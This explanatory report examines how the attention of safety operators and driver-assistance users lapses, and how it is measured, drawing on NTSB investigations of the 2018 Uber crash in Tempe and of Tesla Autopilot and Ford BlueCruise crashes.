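# Attention lapses of safety operators in autonomous vehicle test fleets

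## What safety operators do and how their attention is measured

A safety operator sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car during testing, watches the road and the car, and takes control when the automation fails. Reporters usually call this person a "safety driver", engineers write "fallback test driver", and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, uses "trained specialist". The operator supervises the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that are meant to do the whole driving task but are not yet trusted to do it alone.

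### Why test cars carry a person

Developers test unfinished systems on public roads because they can learn only so much from test tracks and simulators. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) compares the operator to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, whose student soon learns all they can in a parking lot and has to go out into traffic. Templeton concedes that testing on public roads puts the public at risk, and thinks the main question is how much. He argues that nobody will accept a car for unsupervised use until it has a good record on real roads, which it can build only with a person on board.

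California requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. Each phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. But Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out that a car's performance with a safety driver does not necessarily predict its performance without one.

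Testing with safety operators is a temporary stage for any one fleet. In November 2026, Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, removed the operators from its test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). But companies tend to use operators again in each new city. Waymo was selling driverless rides in about 15 cities by October 2026 and still had people behind the wheel in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and the Boston area, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026).

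### The operator's tasks

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program under the standards body SAE, has published a detailed description of the job as voluntary guidance. AVSC (2019) gives the operator one responsibility, operating the vehicle safely, and divides it into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one.

Safety operators have to watch the road, as any driver does, and also the automated driving system (ADS). They have to know whether the ADS is on, what the latest software does badly, and whether the car's behavior fits the scene ahead. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) wants operators to practice telling whether the ADS is engaged, since a mistake can leave nobody driving.

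Safety operators have to keep their hands and feet ready to take control. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*, written in late 2018 after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, described fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. Waymo's operators in Philadelphia keep their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once, PhillyVoice reported. Keeping a hand close to the wheel saves a fraction of a second, but the hand is in the way when the wheel spins. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, cites federal records obtained by the news site TechCrunch that list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the injuries she describes came from sudden braking, but in one case a fast-moving steering wheel caught a man's hand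 and bent it until he heard a crack.

Safety operators also take over driving when necessary. The crew logs odd behavior and documents every unplanned intervention so that engineers know what the car did wrong. This work is hard to reconcile with the idea that an operator has a single responsibility, because a person writing a note is not watching the road. When two people ride in the car, the one in the passenger seat usually does the typing.

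Shifts are long for a task that demands concentration. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, and Axios found that companies usually limited a stint in the driver's seat to about two hours. AVSC acknowledges that no definitive research supports any shift limit for this job, and refers companies to the federal limits for pilots, truckers and train crews. It also bans personal phones, food and headphones for the operator. AVSC notes that as the technology improves and failures become rarer, the operator has to stay vigilant for longer stretches with nothing to do. Psychologists had studied that problem in other monitoring jobs long before anyone tested a self-driving car.

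### Levels of automation, and three people who supervise

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2, partial automation, it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may stop watching but has to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its operating conditions and can stop the car safely by itself. A Level 5 system could do the same anywhere a person could drive.

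People often misread the levels of driving automation, which describe a system's design. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE text of the scale, defines each level by the roles the design assigns to the person and the machine, whatever either actually does. A Level 4 prototype is therefore still Level 4 with an operator on board, and a Level 2 system is still Level 2 if its driver naps. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the state's testing rules, treats a car as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not someone on board is monitoring it, and expects the test driver to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately.

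So the car may be labelled Level 4 while the person in it does something close to a Level 2 driver's job. Professional guidance treats the two separately. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 and excludes Level 1 and 2 features. Research on attention draws on all three groups in the table below, often with little comment on how they differ.

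| | Safety operator in a test car | Owner supervising partial automation | User of conditional automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May look away from the road? | No | No | Yes, until the system asks for a takeover |
| Training | Classroom, track and supervised road driving, with staged faults | Usually an ordinary license and the owner's manual | Usually an ordinary license and the owner's manual |
| Pay and hours | Paid shifts on the company's schedule | Unpaid, for as long as the trip lasts | Unpaid, for as long as the trip lasts |
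| Routes | The company's test plan, often the same streets many times over | The owner's own trips | The user's own trips, where the system allows |
| Who has to notice a failure? | The operator, with or without an alert | The owner, with or without an alert | Mainly the system, which then alerts the user |

Safety operators are specially trained. In 2018 the training typically lasted at least a month, Axios reported, and included track sessions in which an instructor with a computer could make the steering wheel turn hard left without warning. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out a formal credential, available since July 2026. Operators do not always work for the developer. Waymo's testers work for a contractor, Transdev, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

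Tesla owners and paid operators both have to watch a machine that mostly works, so the temptation to look away should be similar. Training, pay and a supervisor who may review the video should help an operator stay attentive, but eight hours on the same few streets should make it harder, whereas a bored owner can switch the system off and drive. The job descriptions don't show which of these effects is larger, so it is unclear how far a study of Tesla owners applies to operators. Studies of conditional automation are less comparable, because they mostly measure how fast people respond to an alert, and a safety operator may never get one.

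### The steps of an intervention

A takeover request is an alert that tells the person to take control. An older SAE summary of the levels, *automated driving*, calls it a "request to intervene". Test cars can issue one when their software detects a fault in itself. An unannounced failure is harder because the person must notice it without an alert, as when the car fails to detect a pedestrian and so gives no warning.

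To correct an unannounced failure, the operator must first be looking at the road or look back at it. The operator must then notice the hazard, which can be missed even by someone looking in its direction. The operator must also judge that the system will not deal with the hazard by itself, which an ordinary driver never has to do. After the operator moves their hands or feet to respond, the car still needs time and distance to brake or swerve.

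A car at 45 mph travels 66 feet per second. It covers 132 feet (about 40 meters) while the operator glances at a screen for 2 seconds, and 330 feet (about 100 meters) during a 5-second glance, which is longer than an American football field between the goal lines.

If a truck is stopped in the lane 250 feet ahead, hard braking on a dry road, at about two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity, will stop the car in roughly 99 feet. That leaves the operator 151 feet, or 2.3 seconds, to react before the brakes take effect. An operator who looks down for 2 seconds just as the truck comes into view has only 0.3 seconds left, which is too little for anyone to react. If the glance lasts 5 seconds, the operator is still looking down when the car hits the truck.

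The judging step takes up part of the same 2.3 seconds even when the operator never looks away. Suppose the ADS normally starts to brake 200 feet from a stopped vehicle. Until the car passes that point, it behaves exactly as it would if the ADS were working. The operator then has 101 feet, or about 1.5 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing, decide, and press the pedal before the last moment for hard braking.

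If the operator always braked at the first sight of the truck, the engineers would learn nothing about the system. Peter Rander, then president of the self-driving company Argo AI, described the compromise to Axios as a "no heroes" policy, in which the car should meet real situations but operators should step in before it gets too close. AVSC's emphasis on anticipation fits this policy, since an operator who knows that last night's software handles stopped trucks badly can do most of the judging before the truck appears.

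### Measures of attention

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they measure pieces of this sequence.

An off-road glance is a look away from the road ahead, which researchers describe by its target, length and frequency. The length of each glance matters more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose two operators each look away for 10 seconds out of every 100, one in ten 1-second glances and the other in two 5-second glances, and a certain failure can be corrected only if the operator's eyes return to the road within 2 seconds of the failure's start. The first operator's glances are too short to cause a miss. The second operator will miss the failure if it begins in the first 3 seconds of either glance, and is therefore exposed for 6 seconds in every 100. Glance data are easy to collect with a driver monitoring system, usually a camera that faces the driver, but they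 only measure where operators look, and an operator can watch the road while thinking about something else.

The detection rate is the share of failures or signals that a person notices. If this rate falls or responses slow during a session, psychologists call the change a vigilance decrement. The detection rate should be reported with a count of false alarms, because an operator who grabbed the wheel at every intersection would miss no failures there but would also prevent the system from being tested.

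Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the person's first control action. It is the most popular measure in the field, but the average leaves out people who never respond, because they have no takeover time. The mean could be 2 seconds even if a fifth of the participants never responded.

The most useful number for judging a test fleet's safety is the miss probability, the chance that the operator does not correct a given failure in time. Multiplying it by how often the car fails gives the rate of uncorrected failures. Templeton suggests that operators might miss one incident in 100, in 1,000 or in 100,000, and that companies should find out which. He cites reports that Uber's cars needed help about every 13 miles and that Google's had once managed 80,000 miles. With a miss probability of 1 in 1,000, Uber's cars would have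 an uncorrected failure about every 13,000 miles and Google's every 80 million. By comparison, he puts human drivers at about one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles, although many uncorrected failures would not cause a crash.

The operator's miss probability probably rises as the car improves. If the operator of the better car has grown so used to it driving well that he misses one failure in ten, the 80 million miles shrink to 800,000. A more reliable car makes the car and operator together safer only if the operator's miss probability rises more slowly than the car's failure rate falls. Templeton suspects there may be a "valley of danger" where a system is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not yet good enough to go unsupervised.

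Companies do publish one related number, the count of disengagements, which are occasions when the operator or the system ends automated control. This count is a poor measure of attention because it includes only the failures that somebody or something caught. AVSC avoids the word "disengagement" because people also use it when the operator switches the system off for a rest break or at the end of a test.

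Evidence on these measures comes from experiments, observational studies and crash reports. In an experiment, the researcher stages the failure and decides who experiences which conditions, so the results can show that a condition, such as an hour of flawless automation, causes people to respond late or not at all. An observational study, such as a naturalistic driving study that records ordinary trips with cameras and vehicle data, can show how often and how long people look away, but it captures few serious failures and makes it hard to separate causes. A crash report can reconstruct a single lapse almost second by second, but it can't show how many similar lapses happened when nothing was in the road.

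## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was the only person on board, and she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

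The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. NTSB staff had the car's sensor log, video of the operator's face, the log from her work tablet, and the streaming records for her personal phone, so they could match what the car detected with where she was looking to within about a second.

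### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been in automated mode for 19 minutes. It was traveling in the right lane at close to the 45 mph speed limit, on a dry road with streetlights. Herzberg came from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. She had to walk past the start of two left-turn lanes and across the left through lane to reach the car's lane.

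The table sets the car's log beside the operator's gaze. The times for her gaze are approximate.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
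| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, traveling along the left lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still, then traveling along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
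| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software recognizes an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| 1 | about 43 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. The software relied on an object's past positions to predict its path, and it discarded them every time the object's classification changed. It then had no speed for the object, so it either treated the object as stationary or assigned it the usual goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Herzberg was walking toward the car's path the whole time, but the software did not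 place her even partly in it until 1.5 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road midblock among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from the victim's observed movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The car slowed a little shortly before the crash because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection, not because it was responding to Herzberg. An operator watching the road might well have mistaken the slowing for the start of a response to her.

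### Why the emergency was left to the operator

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software could check that the hazard was real and look for a way around it, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded at the start of the second, so the operator could take over in time only if they had already seen the hazard.

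If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car then braked up to that limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

Uber said the delay was meant to reduce the risk of false alarms, in which a car brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there. The concern had some basis, since other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, although nobody has said how many of those collisions followed a needless stop. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying braking may be reasonable in an unfinished system. But it criticized Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake for a crash the car could no longer avoid, which removed protection without replacing it.

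The much-discussed one-second delay probably mattered less than the four seconds of misclassification before it. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and the emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact. At that rate, braking immediately would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 mph.

The Volvo XC90 also came with its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision ahead with a car, pedestrian or cyclist and then brakes automatically. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the ADS was on. The two companies explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the Volvo's brake module could not choose between two sets of commands.

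Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety working, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, ran a closed-course test with a standard XC90 and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. By the time Uber returned to public roads, nine months after the crash, it had resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its own radars to another frequency, and City Safety stayed on.

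Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, so that night only one person could step in if the software misread a pedestrian. She received an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, which made the failure effectively unannounced.

### Where the operator was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. NTSB staff reviewed the cabin video and found that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit to cover about a third of a mile.

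That look happened on the first lap, about 23 and a half minutes before the crash, on the same section of North Mill Avenue, and it had no consequences.

In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of the looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final look lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact, so it was not unusual for her that night. She looked down just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and the car traveled more than 300 feet before she looked up.

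The operator steered left 0.18 seconds after the alert, which is probably too soon for her to have been responding to the sound. More likely she was reacting to what she had seen when she looked up. Either way, the car was already too close to stop.

According to the log, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging about 19 minutes before the crash, and she took control 3 seconds later. She noted the event on the tablet and switched the ADS back on within 10 seconds. This is only one event, but it was a prompt response to a failure that came with an alert, even though she later missed a failure that came without one on the same trip.

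What she was looking at is in dispute. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The evidence is against her on most of this:

- The cabin video shows her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the center console, out of the camera's view.
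- The tablet's log contains no input from her after the disengagement 19 minutes earlier, and the tablet showed nothing in that time that needed any.
- Records that Tempe police obtained from the streaming companies show her account playing a television show without a break from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

No camera recorded the phone's screen, and a streaming record can prove only that the show was playing. The NTSB inferred from the direction of the operator's gaze and the place where she had put the phone that she was watching it. Investigators also found a slot just below the tablet that would hold a phone in good view of the driver, though the video doesn't show a phone there. The inference is strong. In a different version of her account, she was using the messaging app Slack for work. That would explain why the tablet's log is empty, but she said the company phone was on the passenger seat,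 and she wasn't looking there.

The streaming record is also evidence about why she looked away. The show began about three minutes before the car entered the public road, at a calculated time of about 9:19 p.m. Boredom on that trip therefore can't have led her to start the show, though boredom on earlier trips may have.

### How long an attentive operator would have had

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. The range reflects different assumptions about when the operator could first have noticed her.

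The more generous scenario starts 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar detected Herzberg. The car was then finishing a curve under a highway overpass, and drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lanes. The stricter scenario starts at 3.9 seconds, when the car came out of the curve about 243 feet from the point of impact and Herzberg had just stepped into the left through lane. An operator watching a straight road would normally have seen her from then on. The NTSB allows the operator 3.5 seconds to reach maximum braking in the first scenario and 1.9 seconds in the second.

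The second figure looks too low. The following arithmetic uses the NTSB's own inputs, a speed of 44 mph and the 0.92 g of braking that Tempe police measured at the site:

- 44 mph is 64.5 feet per second, and 0.92 g is 29.6 feet per second squared.
- The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), which is about 70 feet.
- That leaves 243 − 70 = 173 feet to cover before braking must start.
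- At 64.5 feet per second, the car covers 173 feet in about 2.7 seconds.

The same sum from 350 feet gives 4.3 seconds instead of 3.5.

The NTSB doesn't show how it reached its figures, so any explanation of the gap is a guess. It may have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact. A footnote gives the stopping time as 2.1 seconds, and 5.6 minus 2.1 is 3.5. For the later starting point, 3.9 minus 2.1 is 1.8, which is close to 1.9. That method would understate how long the operator had to start braking. The time to impact assumes that the car never brakes, so it includes only 1.1 seconds for the last 70 feet, which a braking car needs about 2 seconds to cover. Alternatively, the investigators may have left a margin for the brakes to reach full force.

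Whichever figure is right, the operator had to notice Herzberg, judge that the car would not avoid her, and reach the brake within that time. Uber's instructions made the judgment harder. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something, so an operator who followed the instructions would have waited slightly longer before braking.

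Four nights after the crash, police tested how visible Herzberg would have been by driving the same SUV toward an officer of about her height, who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see the stand-in from 637 feet. NTSB investigators who were present judged that the streetlights lit the crossing well enough. Video from both of the car's forward cameras shows Herzberg only about 2 seconds before impact, but the investigators found that the road looked considerably brighter to the eye than on the video. However, the driver in the police test was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, which made seeing the stand-in easier than noticing Herzberg unprompted at 44 mph.

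Marc Green disagrees with the NTSB in *Death By Uber 4*, concluding that looking away had no effect on the outcome. Green, who writes about human error and has worked as an expert witness, argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would also have hit Herzberg, given the darkness, her clothing and her unexpected approach from the side, and that supervisors of a reliable automated car would have done even worse.

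That conclusion goes too far, if only because it ignores the possibility of a less severe crash. By the same calculation, an operator who reached full braking 3 seconds after the curve would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39. Green also calls the pedestrian's location very unlikely, but Vasquez and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained its operators with motorized dummies for that reason. The NTSB found only that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The claim about severity is hard to dispute. Avoiding the crash is plausible at 2.7 seconds and rather less so at 1.9.

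### Uber's oversight before the crash

Uber had forbidden operators to use phones while driving, and every car had a camera that would have shown phone use, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber told the NTSB that managers made random spot checks, then conceded that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a rule violation. The Tempe center had 254 operators, 40 cars and 16 supervisors.

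From April 2017 to February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone at the wheel.

Nobody can work out what share of operators the 18 represent. Uber recorded a check only if it turned up an infraction, so the total number of checks is unknown. Even with that total, the rate would not describe the whole fleet, because managers mostly checked people whom someone had already reported. The 18 violations do show that Uber knew about phone use at the wheel a month before the crash, and that Vasquez was not the only operator to do it.

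Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her video. She had worked for the division since June 2017 and had driven the test route 73 times in automated mode since finishing her training. She had no disciplinary record, and no colleague had reported her. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. She may have been attentive for most of those trips, with March 18 an exception, or she may have often watched television at work. Her clean record is consistent with either possibility, because apparently no one was checking the video.

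The NTSB traced the poor supervision to the way the division was organized. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. The phone ban was one item in a policy booklet, and operators did not sign it separately. Uber was supposed to test operators for drugs before hiring, at random and after a crash, but it had never tested Vasquez. It did not test her after Herzberg's death either, even though Vasquez's supervisor came straight to the scene.

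Uber let operators drive for up to 10 hours and required a break only after four and a half. Long hours don't explain this crash, however, because Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. A police officer trained to recognize drug impairment saw no grounds for testing her.

### Cause and blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and having no adequate way to address their automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and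 Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment.

Under its own regulations, the NTSB does not assign blame, but Green thinks it did so here by naming only Vasquez as the cause and listing everyone else as contributors. He agrees with nearly all of the investigation but finds this conclusion astonishing, because the NTSB itself describes people as very poor at monitoring reliable machines. If that is so, he argues, Vasquez behaved as most people would after 72 uneventful laps, and the cause lies with Uber for putting her there without countermeasures. Uber had years and large resources to prevent the death, while Vasquez had a few seconds.

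Green suspects that "probable cause" in practice means the last human act before the crash. He cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 accidents that the NTSB investigated, in which a person was the cause in 26. But Herzberg's step into the road and the software's failure also came just before the impact, so if he is right, the NTSB applied its rule inconsistently. The NTSB left the software out of its probable-cause statement, but Green overstates this omission, because the NTSB criticized both the software's handling of pedestrians and its limits on braking in its findings.

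He also objects to the term "automation complacency", which he considers circular because investigators infer the complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. But the NTSB also had 31.5 minutes of data on the operator's glances before the crash, so it did not have to infer complacency from the crash alone. It is still unproven that reliable automation, and not something else, led her to look away.

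Green also cannot easily argue both that the operator's inattention was irrelevant and that Uber's chief fault was to cause it. If most attentive drivers would have hit Herzberg anyway, then Uber's failure to keep its operators attentive made little difference to this crash, and most of the criticism should be directed at the software, the disabled Volvo brakes and Herzberg's decision to cross. Green can still hold Uber responsible for her death because of the software and the brakes.

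The case for holding Vasquez responsible begins with the difference between losing focus involuntarily and choosing to watch a television show. Although the NTSB emphasized complacency, it described her 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and a failure to do her primary task. She put the phone in place before the drive, and the show was already playing when she reached the road. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that she knew the rule against phone use. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch video. Operators can leave a phone in a bag even if they may be unable to stay alert for hours by force of will, and most research on failing vigilance concerns people who were at least trying to pay attention.

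Landsberg did not think this excused Uber. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and attributed the operator's behavior to her having made the same trip 73 times successfully. He called Uber's managers complacent too, because they had concluded from a run of good results that they didn't need a second person in the car.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because predictable behavior can still be a choice. If a company can foresee that some operators will break the phone rule, it has a duty to catch them, and the operators still have a duty to follow the rule. Green and his opponents differ mainly on how Vasquez compares with other people in her position. If most Uber operators were spending a third of their time looking at phones, the job was producing the behavior and replacing her would have changed little. If she was one of a few, her own choices explain much more.

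The crash is good evidence that a trained operator who is neither tired nor visibly impaired can miss a pedestrian for five seconds, and that a company can have a camera pointed at an operator's face without knowing how she works. It cannot show that 73 laps made Vasquez look away, because the NTSB published glance data for only her, on one trip. Uber's stored video from its other cars could have supplied a comparison if anyone had reviewed it in the same way.

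### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Green argues that prosecutors should not have charged her, and that punishing people for foreseeable errors does nothing for public safety. A driver who killed two people in California while using Tesla's Autopilot also received probation. In TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, says that the law has to balance two correct arguments in that case: people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, and there was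 no evidence that the driver meant to kill anyone.

Much the same could be said of Vasquez, except that she was paid to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she was watching the show, or whether an operator looking at the road would have stopped in time.

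## Crash investigations of supervised driver assistance

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its owner. He was commuting rather than testing the car, but his duty to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes was much like Vasquez's. The NTSB has investigated several crashes in which owners using partial automation failed in that duty.

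### Tesla's Autopilot at Williston and Culver City

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers the Mountain View crash in full and summarizes three others. Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. At the time, it monitored drivers only by sensing whether their hands applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. On a divided highway, behind another vehicle and above 45 mph, a driver could go 3 minutes without touching the wheel before a visual alert appeared, and another 15 seconds before a chime. At 65 mph, a car would travel about three and a half miles before the chime.

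On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car drove under the semitrailer and the driver died. Autopilot had warned him several times during the trip to put his hands on the wheel, but nothing warned him of the truck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot went under a semitrailer in much the same way in Delray Beach, Florida, and that driver also died.

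On January 22, 2018, in Culver City, California, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a fire truck at 31 mph. The truck was parked diagonally across a freeway carpool lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla had blocked the view of the truck, then changed lanes to avoid it. With no vehicle left to follow, Autopilot sped up toward the truck. The collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 feet away, and the automatic brakes never came on. The driver reported no injuries, and nobody was in the fire truck. The NTSB again found that the driver was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot, and that Autopilot's design permitted both.

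### Mountain View

The Mountain View driver was a software engineer at Apple who took the same freeway to work several times a week. On March 23, 2018, his Tesla Model X was following another car at about 65 mph toward a left exit. A widening triangle of pavement, called a gore, separates the exit lane from the through lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. The paint along one edge of the gore had faded.

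The car was 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet from the barrier when Autosteer turned left into the gore area. Two seconds later, it was in the middle of the gore with no car ahead, so the cruise control began accelerating toward the 75 mph the driver had set. The car hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph. No collision warning sounded, and neither the car nor the driver braked. Tesla had designed its collision-avoidance system to recognize vehicles, not roadside hardware. An earlier crash had already crushed the cushion, and the NTSB thought the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

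An attentive driver could have steered back as soon as the car left its lane. Even when the car was in the middle of the gore, 375 feet from the barrier, the driver still had roughly 2 seconds to start braking, because hard braking at two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity would have stopped the car in about 190 feet. Traffic cones and a fallen barricade also marked the spot.

The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The phone's logs show that a world-building strategy game was on the screen when the car crashed. In the last 11 and a half minutes before the crash, the phone used 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the usual rate for online play. The logs cannot show whether he was holding the phone. He had also used the game between 9 and 10 a.m. on each of the four previous days, while driving to work with Autopilot on. His wife told investigators that he loved such games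 but never played them while driving.

Autopilot had been on for the last 19 minutes before the crash. Early in that period, it gave two visual alerts and one chime telling the driver to put his hands on the wheel. It gave no alerts in the final 15 minutes, although he took his hands off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. The NTSB concluded that monitoring the steering wheel is a poor way to measure attention, because driving is mainly a visual task.

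The driver also knew about this fault. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered toward the gore many times. The car's data showed two similar swerves, on February 27 and March 19, and both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within 2 seconds. After the second, he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median "again." On March 23, an equally fast response would have left almost 4 seconds to spare. Knowing where the automation fails is evidently not enough to prevent a crash if the driver is looking elsewhere when it does.

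The NTSB's finding of probable cause listed Autopilot's steering first and the driver's failure to respond second, with Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. This order is hard to reconcile with Green's suspicion about the Tempe crash, that "probable cause" just means the last human act. The NTSB may have treated the two crashes differently because Autopilot steered a car out of a safe lane, whereas Uber's software failed to respond to someone walking into the car's path.

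### Ford's BlueCruise, with a camera on the driver

After these crashes, the obvious improvement was to monitor the driver's eyes. Ford's BlueCruise does this with a camera on the steering column and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people.

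BlueCruise counted a driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It then gave an alert, which escalated if the driver did not look up, and eventually slowed the car. But any look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 for the whole trip without an alert, while watching the road 4 percent of the time.

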